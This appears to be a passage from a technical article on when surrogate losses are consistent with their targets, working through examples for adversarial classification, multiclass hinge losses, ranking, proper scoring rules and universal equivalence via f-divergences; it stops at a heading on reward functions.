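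The last row fails for another reason. Let the class probabilities be 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and let φ be the exponential loss. Scores of k, k + 1 and −2k − 1 sum to zero, and as k grows the expected loss approaches zero, its lowest possible value. Class 2 has the highest score throughout, so the error rate is 90%, although predicting class 1 would reduce it to 10%. This happens because the third class has probability zero, so its score can fall without adding to the expected loss while the other two scores rise together.

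Even the Lee-Lin-Wahba construction can turn a consistent binary loss into an inconsistent multiclass one. Tewari and Bartlett's example is the loss max(1 − 2m, 2 − m, 0), which passes the two-class test because it is smooth at a margin of zero, but has a kink at −1. If class 1 is impossible and the other classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the best scores are −2, 1 and 1, because the kink keeps the last two equal.

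### Classification against an adversary

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier fail. To measure robustness, researchers count a prediction as correct only if the classifier gives the right label at every point within distance ε of the input. Adversarial training minimises a matching surrogate, the largest value of φ(y·f(x′)) over all points x′ within that distance.

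Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex function of the margin is consistent for this target over all distributions. The problem arises at inputs with η = ½, where the expected loss of a score s is ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s). Convexity makes this at least φ(0), so a score of zero is always optimal. In ordinary classification this does no harm, because both predictions are equally good at η = ½. With an adversary, however, scores near zero can be positive at one point and negative at a neighbouring one. The adversary can then cause an error whichever label is true, which is worse than predicting either label at both points.

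Frank's 2025 paper on adversarial risk bounds gives a simple example. Suppose the two classes are equally common and both are uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius ε around the origin. Let fₙ be −1/n at the origin and 1/n everywhere else. Every example lies within ε of the origin, so the adversary can give a positive example a margin of −1/n by moving it there. A negative example has the same margin at any other point. The adversarial surrogate risk is therefore φ(−1/n), which approaches its minimum, φ(0), as n grows. Yet every fₙ has an adversarial error rate of 100%, while a classifier that always predicts +1 has a rate of 50%.

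A similar problem arises without an adversary if a score of exactly zero counts as an error for both labels, as Ben-David and colleagues assume. At an input with η = ½, a score of zero minimises every convex surrogate, but under this convention its error rate is 100%. Meunier and colleagues therefore treat a score of zero as predicting one of the two labels. The consistency theorem for convex losses needs a convention of this kind.

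Frank and Niles-Weed later found the exact condition for losses that are continuous, never increase and approach zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if some score s satisfies

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) < φ(0)

A loss φ qualifies if the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is below φ(0) at some score s. One such loss equals 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of 1, and stays there. At s = 1 the average is ½, while φ(0) is 1. The sigmoid loss is non-convex but still fails, because its average equals φ(0) at every score. Shifting its curve to the right fixes this. Every loss that qualifies is non-convex, so there is no longer a guarantee that every local minimum is global.

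Convex losses can still be consistent for particular distributions. Meunier and colleagues proved that any loss that passes the ordinary test is also adversarially consistent when some classifier has an adversarial error rate of zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that, for data with a probability density, a convex loss that passes the ordinary test and approaches zero for large margins is adversarially consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is essentially unique. Here, two optimal classifiers count as the same if every classifier that agrees with them wherever they agree with each other is also optimal.

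For example, suppose each class follows a bell curve, with equal spreads and means of 0 and 2. If the adversary can move inputs by less than 1, the best classifier puts a threshold at 1, and a convex loss is consistent. If the adversary can move them by more than 1, any threshold has an adversarial error rate above 50%. Always answering +1 and always answering −1 both achieve 50%, so there are two very different optimal classifiers and consistency fails. If the curves instead have the same mean but different spreads, the best classifier is essentially unique however far the adversary can move inputs.

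The best classifier is essentially unique if and only if, under some optimal attack, the altered inputs almost never have two equally likely labels (η = ½). Frank's 2024 paper also cites a distribution where uniqueness fails for every positive ε, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. So a small ε doesn't guarantee consistency, and which well-behaved distributions meet the uniqueness condition is still an open problem.

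### Ranking, and the number of scores a surrogate needs

A ranking system usually gives each item one score and sorts the items by score. A natural target is pairwise disagreement, the number of pairs the system orders against people's preferences. The usual surrogates apply a binary loss to the difference between two items' scores, as do several methods for training language models on human preferences.

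Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority and has 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.95 expected disagreements. With the squared loss on all three pairs, the best score differences for the pairs taken separately are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.9 for B over C. Three scores can't produce all these differences, since the first two would give B and C equal scores. The closest fit gives A about 0.07, B about 0.27 and C about −0.33. B scores highest because its large lead over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Sorting by score therefore gives the order B, A, C, which raises the expected number of disagreements to 1.05.

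Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) showed in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* that many common ranking surrogates are inconsistent, even under low-noise conditions. They also connected the problem to computational complexity, because finding the order with the fewest expected disagreements is NP-hard in general when majority preferences form cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A). A consistent surrogate that a computer could always minimise in polynomial time would find that order, so none exists unless P = NP.

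That argument doesn't rule out a consistent convex surrogate that is slow to minimise. In *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012) proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for pairwise disagreement when the system gives each item one score and sorts by it. The proof doesn't assume that P differs from NP. They proved the same for two measures of search quality: average precision, which is higher when relevant results come near the top, and expected reciprocal rank, which models a reader who stops at the first satisfying result.

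A convex surrogate can be consistent here if it uses one score for every pair of items and fits each pair's average preference separately with the squared loss. In the example, those scores would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which are enough to recover the order A, B, C. But this approach needs 4,950 scores for 100 items, and its decision rule has to solve the NP-hard problem of turning pairwise preferences into an order.

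Ramaswamy and Agarwal introduced the convex calibration dimension to measure this requirement. *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions* (Wang and Scott, 2020) describes it as the smallest number of scores with which a convex surrogate can be calibrated for a given target. The definition allows any decision rule, however hard to compute. For pairwise disagreement, Ramaswamy and Agarwal proved that the dimension grows with the square of the number of items, so one score per item is not enough, whatever the decision rule.

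For the 0-1 loss with n classes, the dimension is n − 1, but it can be far lower if the classifier may abstain. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a consistent convex surrogate for this setting that needs only log₂ n scores, rounded up. With 1,000 classes, that is 10 scores instead of 999. Their surrogate gives each class a code of +1s and −1s, applies the hinge loss to each position, and keeps the largest of these losses. The loss for abstaining is half the loss for an error, so the classifier has to identify the likeliest class only when that class has a probability above ½.

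### Finding the target for which a surrogate is consistent

The scores that minimise an inconsistent surrogate at each input may still be correct for another target. In *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2022) proved that every polyhedral surrogate, such as the hinge loss, is consistent for some discrete target when paired with a suitable decision rule. A discrete target is a loss defined on a finite set of predictions. They also proved the converse, that every discrete target has a consistent polyhedral surrogate. An earlier version of the theory appeared in their 2019 paper, *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*.

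The proof places each prediction of the discrete target at a point in the space of scores. This placement is an embedding if it meets two conditions:

- At each point, the surrogate loss equals the target loss of the matching prediction, whatever the label.
- A prediction is optimal for the target at exactly those label probabilities for which its point is optimal for the surrogate.

For the binary hinge loss, the embedding points are scores of −1 and 1. At these points, the loss is 0 if the label matches the score and 2 if it doesn't, so it embeds twice the 0-1 loss.

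To find the target of an unfamiliar polyhedral surrogate, one divides the space of scores into regions where the loss is linear for every label. The expected loss is then also linear on each region, whatever the label probabilities, so its minimum always occurs at some corner of a region. The surrogate's values at those corners define the discrete target. (For losses that depend only on differences between scores, one score has to be fixed first, or the regions have no corners.)

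A decision rule must also handle scores near these corners, because training only approaches the minimum. Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that a rule is calibrated if and only if optimal scores are always at least some fixed positive distance from any scores that the rule turns into a suboptimal prediction. Because a polyhedral loss has only finitely many sets of optimal scores, one distance can work for all of them.

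Smooth losses can be consistent without embedding the target loss. The logistic loss is consistent for the 0-1 loss but doesn't embed it, because its lowest expected value is a curved function of η, while the lowest expected 0-1 loss is piecewise linear.

### Crammer-Singer and abstention

The Crammer-Singer loss has two kinds of corner that matter. When all scores are equal, the loss is 1 for every label. When one class leads by 1 and the rest are level, the loss is 0 if that class is correct and 2 if it isn't. Halving these values gives the loss for classification with an option to abstain, which is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and ½ for abstaining, represented here by the tie.

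With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best guess is wrong 60% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.6. Abstaining is better because its loss is 0.5. The equal scores that made the surrogate inconsistent for accuracy are therefore the correct output for this target.

Ramaswamy and colleagues proved this consistency with an explicit bound. Their decision rule predicts the top-scoring class if its lead exceeds a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and abstains otherwise. The excess abstention risk is at most the excess Crammer-Singer risk divided by 2·min(τ, 1 − τ). At τ = ½ the divisor is 1, so a classifier within 0.02 of the lowest surrogate risk is also within 0.02 of the lowest abstention risk. They proved a similar bound for the one-versus-all hinge loss, which trains a separate yes-or-no score for each class and, like the Crammer-Singer loss, is inconsistent for the ordinary error rate.

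### Weston-Watkins and ranking with ties

Wang and Scott used the embedding method to find the target of the Weston-Watkins loss. Its predictions are ordered partitions, which rank the classes and allow ties, except for the partition that ties them all. With three classes there are 12 of these predictions. Writing 12|3 for "classes 1 and 2 tie for first, and class 3 comes last", three of them have these losses:

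| Prediction | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Expected loss at 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Expected loss at 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1\|23 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| 12\|3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| 1\|2\|3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.10 | 1.55 |

With k classes in two groups, the expected loss is the size of the top group minus 1, plus k times the probability that the label falls outside that group. Adding a class to the top group raises the first term by 1 and lowers the second by k times the class's probability, so it reduces the expected loss only if that probability exceeds 1/k. The Weston-Watkins loss therefore identifies the most likely class when the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, because only that class's probability exceeds ⅓. Wang and Scott proved that the highest score identifies the most likely class whenever that class has a probability above ½, or has a probability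 above 1/k and all the others are equally likely.

Together, the table's three rows give the full conditions for ties with three classes. The Weston-Watkins loss ties the top two classes when the most likely class has a probability below ½ and the second most likely has one above ⅓. The Crammer-Singer loss ties all three classes whenever the most likely class has a probability below ½. If the three probabilities were drawn uniformly from all possible combinations, the Crammer-Singer loss would fail to identify the most likely class a quarter of the time and the Weston-Watkins loss a sixth of the time.

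The difference may help explain an experimental result that consistency for accuracy doesn't predict. Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel compared nine multiclass support vector machines and, as Wang and Scott report, judged the Weston-Watkins version best overall on accuracy and computing time. They also found that it kept working under heavy label noise, where the Crammer-Singer version failed. The consistent Lee-Lin-Wahba version failed on data with few features, even without noise. Bayes consistency assumes that the classifier can be any function, and a linear classifier on a few features is far more restricted than that.

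### Image segmentation and top-k classification

Image segmentation labels every pixel as foreground or background, and the loss from one mistake often depends on the other mistakes. A loss is submodular if the amount a given mistake adds never grows as other mistakes accumulate. The Lovász hinge is a convex surrogate for such losses, and researchers use it widely for segmentation. Its consistency was an open question until researchers applied the embedding method to it.

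Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve (2025), in *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge*, showed that the Lovász hinge is usually inconsistent. If the cost f depends only on which pixels are wrong, no decision rule makes the hinge consistent unless f is modular, meaning that each wrong pixel adds a fixed amount to the cost. The Jaccard loss, a standard measure of the mismatch between the predicted and true foreground, also depends on the true labels. For that loss, they proved that the hinge is inconsistent on images of three or more pixels under the usual rule of taking the sign of each score.

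The problem also appears with two pixels and a simpler cost, which is 1 if either pixel is wrong and 0 otherwise. The Lovász hinge is then the larger of the two pixels' hinge losses. Suppose one of the four possible labellings has probability 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each. Predicting the most likely labelling with scores of ±1 gives an expected surrogate loss of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Setting both scores to zero gives an expected loss of 1, which is the minimum whichever labelling is most likely.

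The target for which the Lovász hinge is consistent allows abstention on any subset of the pixels. Its loss is

f(pixels predicted wrongly) + f(pixels predicted wrongly or skipped)

If the classifier labels every pixel, both terms are equal and the loss is twice the original cost. If it skips a pixel, that pixel is left out of the first term but always counted in the second. In the paper's experiments, the skipped regions often matched the parts of an image where the labels were uncertain. A consistent decision rule was hard to find. Simple thresholds on the scores don't always work, so Finocchiaro and colleagues had to derive the rule from the general construction.

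The theory can also produce new surrogates, as it did for top-k classification, where the classifier lists k labels and is right if the true one is among them. Yang and Koyejo had shown that several hinge-like surrogates for this target were inconsistent, and suggested that no surrogate could be convex, consistent and hinge-like at once. The embedding theorem implies that one exists, and Finocchiaro and co-workers constructed it. They also found that the older surrogates' targets are variants of top-k classification that let the classifier list fewer labels or express different levels of confidence. In one variant, the loss is (k + 1)/(k + 1 − s) when the true label is missing from a list of s labels. For k = 5, a miss gives a loss of 6 with a full list but only 1.2 with a single label, so a short list is sometimes better.

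### Intended targets and recovered targets

Crammer and Singer, like Weston and Watkins, designed a loss for accurate classification, and people who use these losses usually judge the results by accuracy. By the consistency criterion, however, the target of the Crammer-Singer loss is abstention and the target of the Weston-Watkins loss is ranking with ties. "The same objective" could therefore mean the target people chose a loss for or the target it is consistent with, and these differ for both losses. Minimising either loss need not minimise the error rate, even though people chose these losses to reduce it.

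The recovered target also depends on the data and the decision rule. On data where every input has a class with probability above ½, abstaining is never the best choice, and the Crammer-Singer loss is consistent for accuracy as well. A Crammer-Singer classifier that always outputs its highest-scoring class never abstains, even at inputs where abstaining is the only optimal prediction for the target its training loss embeds.

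## Does a consistent surrogate single out one target?

The Crammer-Singer loss is consistent for abstention, a target its designers didn't intend. The logistic loss is consistent for many targets, including the error rate, every other weighting of false alarms against misses, and the quality of a ranking. Only the decision rule differs from one target to the next. Consistency alone therefore can't make the error rate the objective of logistic regression, because the same argument would make all the other targets its objective too.

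### One set of scores, many decision rules

Suppose that in screening for a disease, missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Assign a loss of c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a miss, so c = 0.1 here. For a patient who has the disease with probability η, predicting +1 (disease) has an expected loss of c(1 − η), and predicting −1 has an expected loss of (1 − c)η. Predicting +1 has the lower expected loss exactly when η > c, so the best rule compares η with the threshold c. In this example, the test should flag anyone whose probability of disease exceeds 10%. At c = ½, both mistakes have the same loss, and the target is half the error rate.

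Anyone who knows η(x) can apply this rule for every c, and η(x) can be recovered by minimizing some surrogates. A proper loss is a loss on probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecast q equals the true probability η. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. One example is the log loss, which is −ln q for a positive label and −ln(1 − q) for a negative one. Substituting q = σ(s) turns it into the logistic loss of the score s. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) studies losses of this kind, which combine a proper loss with a formula that converts scores into probabilities.

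The optimal logistic score is the log-odds of η, so a threshold of c on the probability becomes a cut-off of ln(c/(1 − c)) on the score. The cut-off is 0 for the error rate and about −2.2 for the screening test. The same trained model works for both targets, and also for targets with more than two possible predictions. For example, if a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the best rule is to abstain whenever η lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

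The optimal score under the hinge loss gives much less information about η. It is 1 when η is above ½ and −1 when η is below ½, so patients with disease probabilities of 5% and 15% both get a score of −1. No cut-off on that score can separate them, although the screening test should flag only the patient at 15%. Multiplying the hinge loss by 0.9 on positive examples and by 0.1 on negative ones can fix this, because the optimal score then changes sign at η = 0.1. But this requires choosing c before training, and training a new model for each different c.

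Tan and Zhang (2020), in *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification*, distinguish probability consistency from classification consistency. The first implies the second, but not the other way round. A proper loss has both, while the hinge loss has only classification consistency.

### The log loss as a mixture of targets

The log loss serves every threshold because it is itself a weighted sum of the costs at all thresholds. Imagine a large group of people who read the same forecast q but face different costs. Each has a threshold c and predicts +1 if q ≥ c. If the label turns out to be +1, everyone with a threshold above q was wrong and pays 1 − c. If it turns out to be −1, everyone with a threshold at or below q was wrong and pays c. Let w(c) be the weight given to people with threshold c. The group's total cost is then

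- for a positive label, the integral of (1 − c)·w(c) from q to 1
- for a negative label, the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to q

With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the factor 1 − c cancels for a positive label, leaving the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q. For a negative label, the factor c cancels, leaving the integral of 1/(1 − c) from 0 to q, which is −ln(1 − q). These are the log loss for the two labels. With a constant weight of 1, the integrals are (1 − q)²/2 and q²/2, which is half the forecast's squared error (the Brier score).

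Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper loss is a mixture of this kind, and every such mixture is proper. Reid and Williamson's *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this result to the Fourier transform, which represents a complicated signal as a combination of simple waves. If H(η) is the lowest expected loss at an input with probability η, then the weights are w(c) = −H″(c). For the log loss, H is the entropy of the label, and its second derivative is −1/(c(1 − c)), so w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)).

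| Loss | Weight w(c) | Weight at c = 0.01, relative to c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | All at c = ½ | 0 |
| Half the squared error | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 25 |
| Exponential | ½·(c(1 − c))^(−3/2) | 127 |

The exponential loss therefore depends heavily on decisions where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. People who know which trade-offs between mistakes matter can choose the weights to match. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for medical risk models by replacing the Brier score's constant weight with an uneven one. The mixture also lets an evaluator measure a proper loss without seeing the forecasts. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), the evaluator asks only whether each hidden score exceeds some threshold. The answer determines the loss at that threshold, and these losses combine into an unbiased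 estimate of the average loss.

When the learner can choose any function, the weights don't affect the optimum, because forecasting η(x) at every input leads everyone to the right decision, whatever their threshold. The excess decision loss at every threshold also approaches zero as the log risk approaches its minimum. If the forecast is q, only people whose threshold c lies between q and η decide wrongly, and their excess loss is |η − c|, which is at most |q − η|. Pinsker's inequality implies that the excess log loss at an input is at least 2(q − η)². Averaging over inputs shows that the excess decision loss at any threshold is at most the square root of half the excess log risk.

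For example, an excess log risk of 0.02 caps the excess cost at 0.1 for every c. At c = ½ each mistake costs ½, so this matches the cap of 0.20 on the excess error. The error-rate bound is one member of a continuous family, and no mathematical property distinguishes it from the rest. The weights do matter for forecasts that fall short of the optimum, and when the model class is limited they can affect which model minimises the loss.

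### Ranking quality as another target

The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Any function that ranks inputs by η(x) maximises it. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the log-odds, which rise with η, so it is consistent for AUC as well as for the error rate.

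To optimize AUC, people often train on pairs instead, using the surrogate φ(f(x) − f(x′)), where x is a positive example and x′ a negative one. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, proved that this surrogate is consistent with AUC for the logistic and exponential losses but not for the hinge loss. Calibration on each pair is necessary for consistency but, unlike in ordinary classification, not sufficient.

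Their proof uses three equally common inputs, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 meet its conditions. Take the first and third inputs. The chance that the third is positive and the first negative is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Weighting the hinge loss on each pair in this way gives these totals:

| Scores of the three inputs | Pairwise hinge loss | AUC |
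|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.04 | 0.612 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1.06 | 0.634 |

The tied scores in the top row minimise the hinge loss but do not rank the second input above the first. For any single pair, the hinge loss is lowest when the scores differ by exactly 1. But if the second input leads the first by 1 and the third leads the second by 1, the third leads the first by 2. Lowering the first input's score from 0 to −1 reduces the loss on its pair with the second input by 0.10 but increases the loss on its pair with the third by 0.12.

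The logistic loss avoids this conflict. Its best score difference for a pair is the difference between the two inputs' log-odds, so scoring each input by its own log-odds is optimal for every pair at once. No scores could do this in the earlier example of three items ranked by people's preferences, because the preferences between pairs could take any values. Here, a single probability for each input determines the chances for every pair.

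The pairwise loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, and it can't determine where positive predictions should begin. Gao and Zhou proved that the pairwise exponential loss is consistent for the error rate once a suitable threshold is chosen, and that the ordinary exponential loss is consistent for AUC. AdaBoost minimises the ordinary loss to classify, and RankBoost minimises the pairwise loss to rank, but with unlimited data each method optimises both targets. So you can't tell from AdaBoost's optimal scores alone whether its user wanted a low error rate or a high AUC.

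AUC is also connected to the mixture of thresholds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Hand with showing that the AUC of a classifier with accurate probabilities is equivalent to an average of cost-weighted errors. The weights follow a distribution of costs that the paper considers undesirable. On this reading, AUC has assumptions about costs built into it, even though it appears to need none.

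### Ranking imperfect classifiers

The discussion so far covers only behavior at or near the optimum. In a stricter sense, a surrogate and its target have the same objective only if they rank all classifiers in the same order. Consistent surrogates fail this test even on very small examples.

Suppose two classifiers label the same ten examples. The first has a margin of 0.1 on all ten, so it makes no errors. The second has a margin of 5 on nine and −0.1 on the tenth, so it makes one error.

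| | Cautious | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0% | 10% |
| Mean logistic loss | 0.644 | 0.080 |
| Mean exponential loss | 0.905 | 0.117 |
| Mean hinge loss | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Mean squared loss | 0.81 | 14.5 |

The logistic, exponential and hinge losses are all about eight times lower for the classifier with the higher error rate. The squared loss ranks the two classifiers correctly, but only because it penalises correct predictions that have a margin of 5. All four losses are Bayes consistent, so Bayes consistent losses can rank classifiers differently from each other and from the target.

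This is compatible with consistency, which limits the error rate only when the surrogate risk is close enough to its minimum. An example with a margin of zero or less has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693, so one error among ten examples raises the mean loss to at least 0.069. Any classifier with a mean loss below 0.069 therefore makes no errors on these ten examples. The confident classifier's mean loss is 0.080, just above that threshold.

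The ranking reverses because the two losses count mistakes at different thresholds. Suppose for simplicity that all ten labels are positive. The cautious classifier's margins correspond to a forecast of 52.5% on every example. The confident classifier forecasts 99.3% on nine examples and 47.5% on the tenth. At thresholds between 0.475 and 0.525, the cautious classifier makes no mistakes and the confident one makes one. At thresholds between 0.525 and 0.993, the cautious classifier is wrong on all ten examples and the confident one is wrong on only one. The error rate counts only mistakes at a threshold of ½, while the log loss adds up weighted errors at every threshold, so the confident classifier has the lower log loss.

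Choosing a different surrogate can't remove the problem. Suppose φ(a) > φ(b) for two positive margins a and b. A classifier with margin a everywhere makes no errors, but it has higher surrogate risk than one that has margin b on all but a small enough share of inputs and is wrong on the rest. A similar argument applies if φ takes different values at two negative margins. So φ can order all classifiers as the error rate does, on every distribution, only if it is constant over correct predictions and constant over wrong ones. Such a loss is the 0-1 loss, rescaled or shifted, except perhaps at a margin of exactly zero.

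Two strictly proper losses can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose ten events all occur. One forecaster gave each a probability of 65%, and another gave 99% to nine of them and 1% to the tenth. The second forecaster has the lower Brier score (0.098 against 0.123), but the first has the lower log loss (0.431 against 0.470). A forecast of 1% for an event that occurs is wrong at every threshold above 0.01, including the low thresholds that the log loss weights most heavily.

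This happens with real forecasts too. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the Brier score and the log score rank two forecasts, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite orders, and according to the paper there is no obvious reason to favour one strictly proper score over the others. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the ranking of methods for combining forecasts can also depend on the score. In both cases, a perfect forecast would minimise either score.

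### Choosing the features as well as the classifier

There is an intermediate test between sharing an optimum and agreeing on every classifier. In *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences*, Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009) considered learners that choose both how to summarise the input and a classifier that uses the summary. One of their examples is a network of sensors that can each send only a few bits to a central computer, so the designer has to decide which bits to send before anything can be classified.

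For a given loss and summary, the lowest achievable risk is that of the best classifier that uses the summary. Nguyen and colleagues call two losses universally equivalent if, on every distribution, ranking the summaries by lowest achievable risk gives the same order under both losses.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and the clinic can afford only one of two diagnostic tests. Test A has two equally common results; one puts the probability of illness at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. Test B gives a certain diagnosis for 36% of patients, half of whom are ill, and no information about the other 64%, half of whom are also ill.

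| Lowest achievable risk | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Hinge | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Logistic | 0.611 | 0.444 |
| Exponential | 0.917 | 0.640 |
| Squared | 0.840 | 0.640 |

If the clinic already has one of the tests, minimising any of these surrogates gives the most accurate classifier for that test. But if the clinic also uses the logistic loss to choose the test, it will choose test B, which has an error rate of 32%, over test A, which has an error rate of 30%. With the hinge loss, it will choose test A. More data won't correct the choice made with the logistic loss, because the risks being compared are already those on the whole population.

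The logistic loss again reflects a wider range of decisions. When errors are weighted by how bad they are, test A has the lower expected error only for thresholds between about 0.47 and 0.53. For a clinic that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, the expected weighted error per patient is 0.050 with test A and 0.032 with test B. Whether choosing test B is a mistake depends on whether accuracy was the target.

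### When two losses are universally equivalent

Nguyen and colleagues found the exact condition using f-divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are. Let μ(z) be the probability that an example is positive and has summary z, and let π(z) be the probability that it is negative and has summary z. For a convex function f, the f-divergence is the sum over all z of

π(z)·f(μ(z)/π(z))

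They proved that for any margin loss φ, the lowest achievable risk is minus an f-divergence, with

f(u) = −(lowest value over scores s of φ(−s) + u·φ(s))

The ratio u is the odds that an example with that summary is positive. For a given loss, a summary with a larger divergence has a lower achievable risk, so choosing the summary with the lowest risk means choosing the one that best separates the classes, as measured by that loss's divergence.

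| Loss | f(u) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | −min(u, 1) | Variational distance |
| Hinge | −2·min(u, 1) | Variational distance |
| Exponential | −2√u | Hellinger distance |
| Squared | −4u/(u + 1) | Triangular discrimination |
| Logistic | −u·ln((u + 1)/u) − ln(u + 1) | Capacitory discrimination |

Two losses are universally equivalent if and only if their functions satisfy f₁(u) = k·f₂(u) + a·u + b for some constants k > 0, a and b. In the sum over z, the term a·u contributes a times the overall probability of a positive label, and b contributes b times the overall probability of a negative label. Both amounts are the same for every summary, so they don't change the order. The hinge loss is universally equivalent to the 0-1 loss, with k = 2. The logistic, exponential and squared losses are not, because their functions are smooth and no choice of constants turns them into a function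 with a single corner at u = 1.

The condition means that two losses are universally equivalent exactly when their threshold weights are proportional. Adding a·u + b to f adds a straight line to H(η), the lowest expected loss at an input, and so leaves the threshold weights −H″ unchanged. The 0-1 loss has all its weight at ½, while a strictly proper loss has some weight in every interval of thresholds, so no strictly proper loss is universally equivalent to the 0-1 loss. The logistic loss can be used for every misclassification cost because its weight is spread this way, and for the same reason it is not universally equivalent to the 0-1 loss.

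The shape of a loss can be a poor guide to its weights. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a loss that equals e^(−m) for positive margins, like the exponential loss, and 2 − e^m for negative ones. This nonconvex loss has the same lowest expected loss at every input as the hinge loss, so it is universally equivalent to the 0-1 loss.

A linear bound on the excess error isn't enough for universal equivalence either. Mohri and Zhong's linear-core version of the exponential loss has such a bound, but its lowest expected loss at each input is the sum of the hinge and exponential values. That sum is 1.52 for test A and 1.28 for test B, so minimising it would also lead the clinic to choose test B.

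All losses agree in some cases. If one summary is a coarser version of another, its achievable risk is at least as high for every loss. More generally, by a theorem that goes back to Blackwell, if one summary gives an error rate at least as low as another's for every proportion of positive examples, it also gives a risk at least as low for every loss. Losses disagree only when each summary has the lower error rate for some proportions, as with tests A and B.

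Universal equivalence is still weaker than agreement on individual classifiers. The hinge loss satisfies it, yet that loss was about eight times lower for the confident classifier than for the cautious one. Universal equivalence compares summaries only by the best classifier available for each, so it does not determine the order of the other classifiers.

### More than two classes

In *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk*, Duchi, Khosravi and Ruan (2016) extended the result to any number of classes, with almost the same condition. Two losses are universally equivalent if and only if the lowest expected loss of one, as a function of the class probabilities, is a positive multiple of the other's plus a linear function and a constant.

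The Lee-Lin-Wahba loss with the hinge passes because, with k classes, its lowest expected loss is k times that of the 0-1 loss. Duchi and colleagues constructed a convex loss whose lowest expected loss equals that of the 0-1 loss. It sorts the scores in descending order and takes the largest of several averages of the top scores. The multiclass logistic loss fails because its lowest expected loss is the Shannon entropy, which is curved everywhere, whereas that of the 0-1 loss is made of flat pieces.

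They also restated the result in terms of consistency. Suppose a surrogate is consistent for a target when the learner may use any function. It stays consistent for every set of summaries, on every distribution, if and only if the two losses are universally equivalent. The logistic loss and the error rate aren't, so for some set of summaries minimising the surrogate doesn't minimise the target. The clinic's two tests are one such set.

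Tan and Zhang proved that if a loss has the same lowest expected loss as the 0-1 loss at every class probability, it has a bound that guarantees consistency for the error rate. This condition isn't necessary for consistency, since the logistic loss is consistent without meeting it.

### Metrics that share an optimum

The same distinction applies when people compare two evaluation metrics with no surrogate involved. Pu and colleagues' criterion depends only on the optimal predictors. By that criterion, AUC has the same goal as NDCG, a measure of search quality that gives more credit for relevant results near the top of the list, because both are highest when the items are in order of η.

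AUC and NDCG can differ greatly away from the optimum. Suppose a list has one relevant item and 1,000 irrelevant ones, and the relevant item comes second. AUC is 0.999, a shortfall of 0.001, while NDCG is 0.63, a shortfall of 0.37. Pu and colleagues bounded the shortfall in each metric by a multiple of the shortfall in the other. If the number of relevant items stays fixed while the list grows to n items, the multiple that bounds the NDCG shortfall grows in proportion to n, but the multiple that bounds the AUC shortfall grows only as the square of log n. A high NDCG is therefore much better evidence of a high AUC than the reverse, especially on long lists.

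They also trained recommendation models on MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings. A model trained with a pairwise logistic loss had a higher AUC than ListNet, whose loss depends on the whole list (0.9212 against 0.9207). ListNet had a higher NDCG for the top ten results (0.2434 against 0.2349). The AUC difference is tiny, but the example shows that which model is better can depend on the metric, even when the metrics share an optimum.

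The error rate and AUC don't share all their optima. A classifier can score an input with η = 0.6 above one with η = 0.9, which lowers its AUC, and still have the lowest possible error rate, provided both scores are positive. A predictor with the best AUC also has the best accuracy only if its threshold is well placed, because adding 10 to every score leaves AUC unchanged but can turn every prediction positive. Pu and colleagues omit this condition when they say that every predictor with the best AUC also has the best accuracy.

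### A parallel with reward functions

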